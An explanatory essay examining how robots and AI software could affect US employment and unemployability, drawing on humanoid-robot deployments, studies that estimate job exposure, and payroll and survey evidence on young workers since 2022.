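Agility says its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. At a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, Agility's robot Digit lifts plastic bins off small mobile robots and puts them on conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Digit has moved more than 100,000 bins there, with about 98% accuracy by Agility's account. If every error needs a person's attention, someone has to step in for about one bin in 50. GXO plans to use Digit at two more sites in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026).

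At a factory in South Carolina, a Digit robot loads machine parts into an industrial washer faster than the washer can clean them, an Agility executive says in eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*. A faster human worker wouldn't get more parts cleaned, because the washer sets the pace. In jobs like this, one robot can replace one person even if it would be much slower than a person at open-ended work, so JPMorgan's two-to-one ratio won't apply everywhere.

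The Digit robots now in use work in areas closed off from people, partly because a two-legged robot can fall over. Agility Robotics says a fall poses no danger to staff outside the barrier. But a robot behind a barrier can't help a worker unload a truck or pass her in an aisle. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) says the new model is supposed to work without a cage. GeekWire reports that Amazon, which has invested in Agility, has completed several pilots, and that Agility hopes to work with it again using the new robot.

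Another American company, Figure, put its robots to work at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. Huxiu reports that Figure aimed for more than 99% correct placement and no human interventions during a shift. The totals for parts and hours don't show how often the robots met those targets.

Huxiu also described how the Chinese company Robotera moved its robots to a parcel center in Shenzhen. The robots had sorted about 600 parcels an hour in the company's own building but managed only about 100 at the center. The light was dim and reflective, many parcels were soft or oddly shaped, and the robots lost their connections or froze. Engineers worked on the robots by day and watched over them at night. After about half a year, the robots sorted 1,200 parcels an hour, as many as a skilled worker and more than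 the average one.

The six robots that worked the night shift in Shenzhen are good evidence that robots can match people at a narrow physical task. But the price of a robot leaves out the cost of supervising it. If one engineer who cost $60 an hour had to watch all six, supervision would add $10 an hour to the cost of each robot, which is more than the US federal minimum wage. If the engineer could supervise 60 robots, it would add only $1.

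Huxiu points out that no company has yet published a robot's price, useful hours, number of human interventions and the money it saved, all for the same site. Until one does, the hourly costs of working robots will remain estimates.

### Moravec's paradox

Many things that are easy for people are hard for machines. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as adults, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been improving animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Picking up a wet glass seems easy to us because our brains do the difficult work unconsciously.

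Training data for robots is also scarce. Language models learned from huge amounts of text, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel and do. Roland Berger describes this as the main constraint on humanoids. Companies can collect the data by having people control robots remotely, or they can train robots in simulation, but skills learned in simulation don't always transfer to real objects. Robots already at work can also record what they do, so the shortage should ease as companies deploy more of them.

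Hands are another weak point in the hardware. Roland Berger estimates that a robot hand needs more than 100 sensors to match a human's sense of touch, and that advanced hands last less than a year in heavy use. Digit avoids much of this difficulty because its hands are more like grippers or claws (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). Grippers work well for plastic bins of a standard shape, but would be little use for making a bed or helping someone put on a shirt.

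The consultants' study finds that humanoid robots are approaching human level at tasks in controlled environments but need another five to ten years for open-ended ones. That estimate rests partly on interviews with people in the industry, who may be too optimistic about their own products. The estimate could also be too cautious, because AI has improved faster than many experts expected.

Moravec's paradox describes a pattern in what has been hard for machines, and nothing guarantees that the pattern will last. While it does, machines will have more trouble matching a below-average worker at physical work than at desk work. Most people who read poorly can still fold towels, clear tables and carry a mattress down a narrow staircase about as well as anyone else, so a robot that replaced them at these jobs would have to be about as good as most people. The paradox gives less protection to someone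 who reads poorly and is also too frail for physical work, because the only work left to her is desk work.

### How many robots factories could build

Workers can also stay employable because there aren't enough robots. Companies shipped about 16,500 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to an analyst estimate reported by Modern Robotics & A.I. Chinese companies made about 97% of them. Some, such as Unitree's $13,500 G1, are far cheaper than a Digit, but many of these robots went to research labs and schools rather than to employers.

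At that rate, factories would ship about 66,000 humanoids a year. Roughly 50 million people in the United States alone work in warehouses, transport, factories, construction, kitchens, cleaning and repair.

JPMorgan expects US companies to make 300,000–400,000 humanoid robots a year by 2030 and 1.5 million by 2035 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). Most American manufacturers other than Tesla are aiming for only 10,000–30,000 a year (TMTPost, *摩根大通：到2030年美国人形机器人产量将达30万至40万台*).

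If production grew steadily between those two dates and each robot lasted five years, about 4.6 million American-made humanoids would be in use at the end of 2035. How many workers they could replace depends on how many hours they run and how fast they work. If they worked one shift and produced half as much as a person, they could do the work of about 2.3 million people, or 5% of those 50 million. If they worked 120 hours a week at a person's speed, they could do the work of about 14 million, or 27%. Imported robots would add to these numbers.

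Replacing all 50 million workers would take about 33 million robots if each worked 120 hours a week at half a person's hourly output. Factories would then have to make almost 7 million a year just to replace those that wore out. Roland Berger forecasts that 10 million humanoids will be made worldwide in 2035, or 30 million in its optimistic scenario. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* forecasts slow adoption until the mid-2030s, then growth to about 78 million humanoids in the United States by 2050. If that forecast is right, a shortage of robots could protect many manual workers for another decade or more, but not for a young person's whole working life.

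Manufacturers have missed their plans before. In 2024 Agility expected to make hundreds of its Digit robots and then thousands the following year, according to Fortune (2024). In 2025 its sales totaled $1.8 million, about the price of nine robots. It now plans to have about 800 Digit 5s at work in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. Its largest order, for 1,000 leased robots, depends on the company meeting certain milestones.

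While robots are scarce, they will go mainly to the employers who save the most by using them, as happens with scarce computing. Workers paid close to the wage floor may therefore be among the last to be replaced directly by robots, though displaced warehouse workers could still compete for their jobs.

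## Estimates of how many workers could be affected

Estimates of the share of American workers whose jobs AI could affect range from 3% to 80%. Much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers counted and where they set the cut-off. None of the figures measures how many people would become unemployable, because they cover jobs and not what happens to the people who lose them.

### How researchers build an estimate

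Most estimates start from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists almost 20,000 tasks across about 1,000 occupations. Researchers rate whether a technology could do or speed up each task. They then choose a cut-off above which a job counts as exposed, and add up the workers in those jobs.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers in three occupations (the numbers are invented):

| Occupation | Workers | Share of tasks that machines could do |
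|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerk | 20 | 70% |
| Bookkeeper | 30 | 45% |
| Warehouse worker | 50 | 15% |

With the same machines, the share of these workers counted as exposed depends on the cut-off. It is 20% if a job counts as exposed when machines could do at least half of its tasks, 50% if the cut-off is 40% of tasks, and 100% if it is 10%.

### Why one estimate was 47% and another 9%

The best-known estimate comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of AI researchers, they labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about as either fully automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted these labels from nine ratings of how much an occupation required skills computers were bad at, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model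 gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and all jobs in occupations above 70% counted as high-risk.

Frey and Osborne checked the model by fitting it to half of the 70 labels, and it predicted the other half well. This shows that they labeled occupations consistently, but the labels could still be wrong. A later critique, the Future Skills Centre's *Behind the headline number*, lists these subjective labels among the study's main problems.

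The Labor Department's database can also mislead because it wasn't designed to measure automation. Frey and Osborne describe earlier attempts to use it to rank jobs by how easily companies could move them abroad. In those rankings, lawyers and judges were among the easiest to move, and data-entry clerks were almost impossible to move.

Rating a whole occupation assumes that everyone in it does the same work. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, instead used the Survey of Adult Skills, which asks people what they do at work. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with the tasks that American workers reported and with characteristics such as education and pay, then calculated a probability for each worker. With the same 70% cut-off, only 9% of US workers were at high risk. The average across 21 countries was also 9%,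 with national figures ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria.

Bookkeeping clerks show where the difference comes from. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a 98% chance of being automatable, so they counted all its workers as high-risk. But only 24% of these clerks do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact, which are hard to automate. Frey and Osborne gave retail salespeople a 92% chance, but only 4% of them do their jobs without either.

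Arntz and colleagues' figures also depend on the original 70 labels, so the gap between the two studies doesn't come from a disagreement about technology. When Arntz and colleagues rated individual jobs, the probabilities moved from the extremes toward the middle. The cut-off exaggerates the resulting gap, because a job that drops from 75% to 65% is no longer counted. Part of the shift may be a side effect of their method, since statistical predictions usually vary less than the figures used to fit them.

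Contact with people may also protect fewer jobs than the 9% implies, because an employer could assign all the work that requires it to a few workers and lay off the rest.

Neither figure is a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would automate, so today's low US unemployment doesn't refute their estimate. Arntz and colleagues warn against reading their 9% as expected job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates jobs.

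### Language models

After ChatGPT came out, researchers began to rate tasks for exposure to language models. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would greatly reduce the time a person needs to do it without lowering the quality of the work. People and GPT-4 both rated the tasks. About 80% of US workers had jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had jobs with at least half exposed.

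The result depended even more on what software the raters imagined. By the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the models of the time alone, and as many as 49% did with extra software and other kinds of generative AI.

Exposure in this sense includes AI helping workers as well as replacing them. If AI lets a nurse write up her notes in half the time, that task is exposed, but her hospital may simply have her see more patients.

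Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed, whereas Frey and Osborne had found that low-paid jobs were at greater risk. In 2013, Frey and Osborne thought computers probably wouldn't be able to do creative work for another decade or two, but language models turned out to be good at writing and programming. Today's ratings could be just as wrong about which work will stay hard to automate.

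### Separating software from robots

The recent estimates most useful for judging unemployability treat software and robots separately, because displaced desk workers may have only hands-on work to fall back on.

The consulting firm McKinsey published the leading estimate of this kind in November 2025. Existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, 44% with software and 13% with robots, according to NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*. This assumes that companies redesign their work around the machines. About 40% of jobs are in highly automatable categories, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports. McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* describes the result as "not a forecast of job losses". The 57% also measures hours rather than workers, so it could mean a little over half of everyone's job or all of some people's jobs.

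*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks by whether a company could train AI to do them through reinforcement learning, in which a system practices and gets a score for each attempt. Tasks that require a body get zero, and 43.9% of all tasks did. Every task done by dishwashers and hotel cleaners scored zero. Office and administrative jobs averaged 53.2, close to the 56.1 for computer and mathematical jobs, while construction averaged 7.6. Robots could do only 13% of work hours, which suggests that they still couldn't do most physical work in late 2025, though this compares a share of tasks with a share of hours.

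*How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) ranks 774 occupations by their exposure to future robots. The researchers listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and crossing rough ground, and had a language model rate how closely each one relates to 52 human abilities. They then ranked the occupations by how much they depend on those abilities. Pile-driver operators came first, and drivers of forklifts and similar vehicles came sixth. Telemarketers, whom Frey and Osborne considered highly automatable, came third from last because their work is almost entirely talking.

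Airline pilots ranked fourteenth, although robot pilots aren't available for airlines to buy. The ranking only compares what a job requires with what robot makers hope to achieve, and Sartor and colleagues call it an upper bound. It shows only which occupations are more exposed than others, so it can't be used to estimate what share of workers robots could replace.

Exposure to robots is highest in jobs that pay little and require little education. So the jobs a displaced clerk could most easily move into, such as warehouse work, tend to be the most exposed.

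Employers have been slow to use even the software they already have. Sartor and colleagues cite research that found AI deeply integrated in only 11% of S&P 500 companies.

### What exposure studies leave out

*AI & Jobs*, by the advocacy group TechEquity, reviews 28 studies that news articles often cite. TechEquity counts 13 that find AI is causing or will cause significant displacement, 13 that find the effect unclear, and two that find new jobs will make up for any losses. More than half of the 13 that find displacement used an AI model to judge what AI could do. TechEquity also objects that exposure studies treat a job as a list of separate tasks and assume that employers will replace workers once AI can do those tasks.

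TechEquity's tally should be read with some care, because its own staff chose and sorted the studies and it wants workers to resist what it calls a convenient story for employers. An "unclear" result also isn't evidence that jobs are safe. The objection about employers applies better to headlines than to the studies described here, since Frey and Osborne, Eloundou and colleagues, and McKinsey all say they aren't predicting job losses. The worry about AI raters is stronger, because a model may misjudge work when given only a one-line description of it.

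Even perfect exposure ratings would leave out most of what decides whether someone becomes unemployable. They don't measure how automation changes wages, so a clerk's rating is the same whether her wage floor is $3 or $16 an hour. They don't measure demand either, so a cashier's rating is the same whether or not automation leads her employer to expand. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one person to oversee them. Three jobs disappear if the shop sells no more than before, but some could come back if lower costs let the owner open more shops.

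The database also can't list occupations that don't exist yet, and Frey and Osborne considered only the jobs of 2010. Finally, exposure studies don't measure whether workers would become permanently unemployable, because they rate jobs at one moment and don't track dismissed workers or assess what else they could learn to do.

Tawil treats task-based estimates as an upper bound on disruption from current models. This is reasonable for the tasks those models could take over, but the bound rises as models improve.

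### Which tasks are worth automating

Automating an exposed task can cost more than leaving it to people. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, studied this for computer vision, software that recognizes things in images. They identified 414 tasks in US businesses that it could do, such as checking products for defects. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker has to be. Then they estimated what a system that accurate would cost over five years and compared this with the cost of the workers' time.

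Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have gone bad is about 6% of their work, so it costs the bakery about $14,000 a year. A typical vision system would cost an estimated $1.77 million to engineer and $243,000 a year to maintain. At the paper's 5% discount rate, that comes to about $2.9 million over five years, compared with about $65,000 for the bakers' time. A company paying these wages would need about 220 bakers for the time saved to cover the system's cost.

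Most vision tasks turned out to be like the bakery's. About 36% of jobs included at least one vision task, but only 8% included one worth automating. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of all pay, and it was worth automating 23% of that, or about 0.4% of all pay. The share rises if systems become cheaper or if firms share them:

| Assumption | Share of vision-task pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system at the estimated cost | 23% |
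| One type of cost, such as engineering, is much lower | up to 33% |
| Data and computing are free, and a small team does the engineering | 49% |
| A single system for each task serves the whole economy | 88% |

The share of vision work worth automating, measured by pay, rises slowly as costs fall. If the cost of a system halved every year, the share would reach half by 2026. If the cost fell by only 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Even in the faster scenario, automation would remove at most 6–8% of vision work in a year. By comparison, US businesses eliminated about 11% of private-sector jobs in an ordinary year before the pandemic and created slightly more. Svanberg and colleagues conclude that displacement will be gradual enough for retraining to help. But ordinary job losses usually leave similar jobs open at other firms, whereas a good vision system could remove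 the same task everywhere.

A follow-up study, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), also considers partial automation of tasks. Each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm often saves the most by giving software the easy cases and keeping people for the rest. If every firm needs its own system, it is worth automating work that makes up 10.8% of vision-task pay, and full replacement accounts for only 2.4%. If firms in the same industry group share systems, the total share rises to 96.7%. If the whole economy shares them, it reaches 99.6%, almost all through full replacement. Even then, the savings are less than 4% of all US pay, because few jobs consist mainly of looking at things.

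AI companies already spread development costs this way when they train one general model and sell it to millions of customers. So the figures for firms that build their own systems are probably a poor guide to work that a general model can do without much customization. Svanberg and colleagues expected many tasks to keep needing customization. For example, one manufacturer wanted software to identify its own parts from customers' photos, and no AI company would have had enough pictures of those parts to train a model.

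Both studies compare machines with workers' current pay, so they don't show which tasks machines could do for less than the wage floor.

### Which assumptions change the estimates most

The table below shows how much an estimate grows when one assumption changes:

| What changes | Estimate | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rating whole occupations instead of individual jobs | 9% to 47% of US jobs | 5.2 times |
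| Counting jobs with a tenth of tasks exposed instead of half | 19% to 80% of workers | 4.2 times |
| Adding other software to language models | 3% to 49% of workers | 16 times |
| Adding robots to software | 44% to 57% of work hours | 1.3 times |
| Cutting the cost of vision systems to a bare minimum | 23% to 49% of vision-task pay | 2.1 times |
| Sharing vision systems across the economy | 23% to 88% of vision-task pay | 3.8 times |

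Robots make the smallest difference in this table. They could matter far more for unemployability, because they also affect where displaced workers can go.

### An example with 100 workers

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100 workers, 40 do desk work and 60 do hands-on work. Machines can match the least able 30% in each group, which is 12 desk workers and 18 hands-on workers. Software is cheap enough to replace the 12 desk workers, but whether employers replace the 18 hands-on workers depends on what robots cost.

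If robots are expensive, employers replace only the 12 desk workers. If three-quarters of those workers find other work, mostly hands-on, and the rest never do, three of the 100 workers are permanently unemployable.

If robots are cheap, employers replace all 30. The jobs that the desk workers would have moved to are also disappearing, so suppose 80% of the 30 never find other work. That leaves 24 people permanently unemployable.

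The cost of robots counts twice, because it affects both how many people lose their jobs and how many of them find new ones:

| | A quarter find no other work | 80% find no other work |
|---|---|---|
| 12 displaced | 3 | 9.6 |
| 30 displaced | 7.5 | 24 |

More displacement alone would raise the number of unemployable people from 3 to 7.5, and fewer jobs for displaced workers to move into would alone raise it to 9.6. Together they would raise it eightfold, to 24. A study of exposure to software might rate all 40 desk jobs as exposed, and its estimate would be 40% whether robots were cheap or expensive.

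The shares who never find other work are the least certain numbers here. If half of the 30 displaced workers found jobs that paid at least their wage floor, 15 people would be unemployable instead of 24. Growing demand for care workers could have that effect, as long as robots couldn't do that work.

The people who end up without work may not be the ones machines replaced, because a displaced clerk might take a warehouse job that would otherwise have gone to a slower worker.

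## Employment records since generative AI came into use

US employment records show that fewer young people are getting the kinds of office jobs AI can partly do, but they don't show AI putting large numbers of people out of work. Economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI. Most studies measure changes since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they cover four years at most.

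### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5–5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It uses Eloundou and colleagues' ratings to sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI.

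Employment records from the firms studied show no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between 2022 and 2026 in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers therefore held 19% fewer exposed jobs in 2026 than they would have if those jobs had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

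The missing jobs amount to only about 1% of all jobs at these firms. Young people made up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of those with jobs in 2022 were in the two most exposed groups. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, because they gained jobs in less exposed occupations.

Anthropic publishes data on whether users hand tasks over to its model, Claude, or work on them with it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over, while employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, where people mostly work with the model. This is some of the best evidence that AI is at least partly responsible for the decline, because higher interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce the same pattern.

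### Fewer hires rather than more firings

Employers reduced the number of young people in jobs exposed to AI mainly by hiring fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left or lost these jobs also fell, at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. That rate should have risen if employers were replacing their young staff with AI.

Suppose a company employs 100 young clerks. Each year 40% of them leave or become too old to count as young, and the company hires 40 replacements. If it cuts hiring to 35 a year, it will have 95 young clerks after one year, 92 after two and about 90 after three, without firing anyone.

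Government records show a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Lee Tucker, compares industries within each state using data that link employers to their employees. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, statistically adjusted employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. It stayed stable in less exposed industries.

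Tucker finds that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is a percentage of a smaller workforce. The same would happen at the company in the example. Its staff would eventually settle at about 88 young clerks, so 35 hires would again be 40% of the total. The hiring rate would look normal even though the company was still hiring five fewer people a year than before.

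There may also be some extra layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California that college-educated workers in exposed jobs were more likely to be laid off.

A fall in hiring can hide problems for older workers, because a 45-year-old clerk who keeps her job appears unaffected even though she might struggle to find another if she lost it. There is little sign of this so far, since starting pay for older people hired into jobs exposed to AI has risen slightly faster than for those hired into other jobs.

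### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and some of those differences could also have affected hiring. The table compares employment growth for people aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, before and after adjusting for other differences between occupations:

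| Adjustment | How far the most exposed jobs fell behind |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

After all three adjustments, the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

#### Education

Adjusting for education changes the gap the most. Jobs exposed to AI employ many more graduates, so anything that hurt graduates in general, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, could look like an effect of AI. In a second sample of firms, adjusting for education reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

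But the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect. Language models are good at applying the written knowledge that colleges teach, so AI might hurt graduates because of their education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the results with and without the adjustment as ends of a range.

Young American graduates have been finding jobs more slowly for decades, according to research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland summarized by All4Ed (2026). By 2025 the gap between their unemployment rate and that of young people with only a high school diploma was the smallest since the late 1970s.

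#### Interest rates and the pandemic

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Two papers found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall between those two events, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the figures in the table. But the adjustment uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate the harm to office work from higher rates. Tucker estimates that interest-rate policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment.

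Companies also hired heavily for office jobs during the pandemic, and some of the later decline was a return to normal. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs grew about 13 points faster than in the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. That lead had disappeared by November 2022. The decline continued for more than three years after that, which the end of the pandemic boom alone would not explain.

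#### Remote work

The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that the decline in junior hiring began about six months before ChatGPT's release, and that remote work is a more likely cause than AI. New employees learn more slowly when their colleagues work from home, which may make employers less willing to hire beginners for remote jobs. OPB also reports a New York Fed analysis that found AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates.

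Remote work explains less of the apparent effect of AI in the payroll data, where AI-exposed jobs also fell behind among occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk. But Lambert and Schindler, who used online career profiles and job postings instead of payrolls, found that remote work accounts for much of the effect.

According to the Stanford review, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline among young workers wasn't notable until 2024. AI systems were much weaker in 2022, and few companies used them. So AI probably didn't cause most of the initial drop in hiring, but it is a more plausible cause of the decline since 2024.

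### What national surveys show

The sample of ADP's customers overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI, compared with the whole economy. It also leaves out new firms because it follows a fixed set.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 13 points behind their employment in the least exposed jobs. In the survey, the difference was only about 2 points and could have been zero.

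The payroll data and the survey give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where exposed jobs fell behind by 23 and 21 points respectively. They differ most for education, health care and public administration, where exposed jobs did 7 points worse in the payroll data but 25 points better in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of this difference. The decline therefore seems real in office industries, but the 19% figure probably overstates it for the country as a whole.

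#### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If AI were making it much harder to start a career, unemployment among new graduates should have risen by 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left school. They used the Current Population Survey, from which the government calculates the unemployment rate.

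Unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because new graduates are looking for work. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They also compared young graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree. They found no significant rise in either case.

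They then added people who said they wanted a job but weren't looking for one, whom the official rate leaves out. This raised young graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Their data do show some link between unemployment and jobs that people can do remotely.

The study could have missed a small increase, because a national survey includes relatively few recent graduates. It also measures whether they had work, not whether they had the kind of job they trained for.

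*Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) examines outcomes for students from different college majors, rating each major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates usually took before AI spread. Among graduates of the most exposed majors, employment fell by 5 percentage points at first and earnings fell by 13%, according to the Census Bureau's page for the paper. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries. Those graduates still found work, so they were reabsorbed at lower pay.

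#### Unemployment by exposure

Among workers of all ages, unemployment has risen about equally in exposed and unexposed jobs. The Stanford review finds that since 2022 it has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, finds that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI probably isn't the main reason for the weak job market.

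### White-collar jobs as a whole

A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study the labor market, estimates that the US now has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace, or about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to people not being hired rather than to layoffs.

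The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on assuming that the old trend would have continued. If white-collar employment was going to grow about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, no jobs are missing. The report also names higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic hiring as possible causes. Its evidence about beginners is more direct. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use a lot of AI was 3–8% below its 2021–26 average, while the share in the broader economy barely changed.

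A European Central Bank study, *AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026), also found a shift away from jobs that AI could replace. Other things being equal, employment in US occupations at high risk of replacement by AI grew about 15 percentage points less between 2019 and 2025 than in low-risk occupations, according to Reuters' *AI boom’s US employment, wage impact muted so far, ECB study finds*. The overall effect on employment was small. Half of that period came before ChatGPT, and it includes the pandemic, so generative AI can't have caused the whole 15-point gap.

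Other studies find no clear effect. On October 14, 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a research center that regularly checks US data for effects of AI, reported no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations hadn't clearly followed the spread of AI either.

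Danish data show which workers actually use AI, whereas most US studies only estimate who could. Humlum and Vestergaard linked data on workers' AI use to their employers. According to the Stanford review, AI changed which tasks people did and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. This finding doesn't contradict the American results for beginners, because a comparison of people who already have jobs may miss those employers never hired.

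Even software development, one of the occupations most exposed to AI, hasn't clearly shrunk. The labor economist Guy Berger notes that developers' share of US employment rose over the year to October 2026. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), he considers AI's average effect on the labor market very small so far.

Layoff announcements are weaker evidence than any of these records. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that an executive looks better blaming AI for layoffs than admitting that the company hired too many people after the pandemic. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5% of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many of those had added workers as had cut them.

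### Pay

If machines were lowering the wage ceiling, pay might fall before jobs disappeared. The payroll study finds little difference in base pay between exposed and unexposed jobs, and the European Central Bank finds no growing gap in wages. But base pay excludes bonuses and overtime, and employers are often slow to change salaries.

One study does find slower wage growth. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using data on what people do with Claude. It estimates a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations with heavy use. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners had no significant decline. The study found no detectable effect on employment.

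One might see this if AI were lowering wage ceilings that were still above the wage floor. But few service jobs involve much use of Claude, so the 24.3% figure probably depends on a small number of occupations. An occupation's average wage can also change because different people now work in it. The result would be more convincing if a study that followed individual workers found the same thing.

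### Why the studies disagree

Some of the studies disagree because they measure different things. If a graduate who would have become a junior bookkeeper takes a job in a shop instead, employment of young people in exposed jobs falls by one, but unemployment doesn't change. So Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding of a large gap and Fairlie and Wu's finding of nothing unusual could both be correct.

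Unemployment figures by occupation can also leave out beginners. Government surveys usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't counted under any occupation. If employers stopped hiring beginner bookkeepers, the unemployment rate for bookkeepers might not rise.

Measures of AI exposure also differ. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on how much of their work AI could do but low on how much workers use it now. Data-entry clerks might therefore be in the most exposed group in one study and a much less exposed group in another.

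The level of comparison also matters, because a sector can grow while hiring fewer beginners. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) contrasts Tucker's findings with research that links AI exposure to rising employment across entire sectors.

### What these records can show about unemployability

Even if AI caused the entire 19% gap, that wouldn't show that anyone had become permanently unemployable. Many of the exposed jobs require a degree, so the young workers who miss out on them are mostly not the least able workers, and most could do other paid work. Less exposed jobs have grown for their age group, which suggests that many are doing so.

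In September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Americans Without College Degrees Are Having One of the Best Job Markets in Years", which appears in Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*. If machines were already pushing out the least able workers, people with little education should instead be having an especially hard time. The headline fits the evidence that software has advanced faster than robots, because people without degrees do more physical work. It is weak evidence of what will happen once robots are cheap.

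The payroll study found that in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment in AI-exposed jobs has fallen behind for workers up to age 30, not only for those under 26. Experience may therefore protect these workers less than it protects graduates. The data-entry clerk belongs to this group, but the finding covers only how many people hold such jobs. It doesn't show whether people who lost these jobs, or couldn't get them, found other work.

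Employment totals can't show whether the same people stay out of work. Two towns could each have a tenth of adults without a job on any given day. In the first, everyone might be out of work for about five weeks a year, while in the second, the same tenth of people never work. Only the second town could have people who are permanently unemployable. Researchers would have to follow individuals for years to tell the towns apart.

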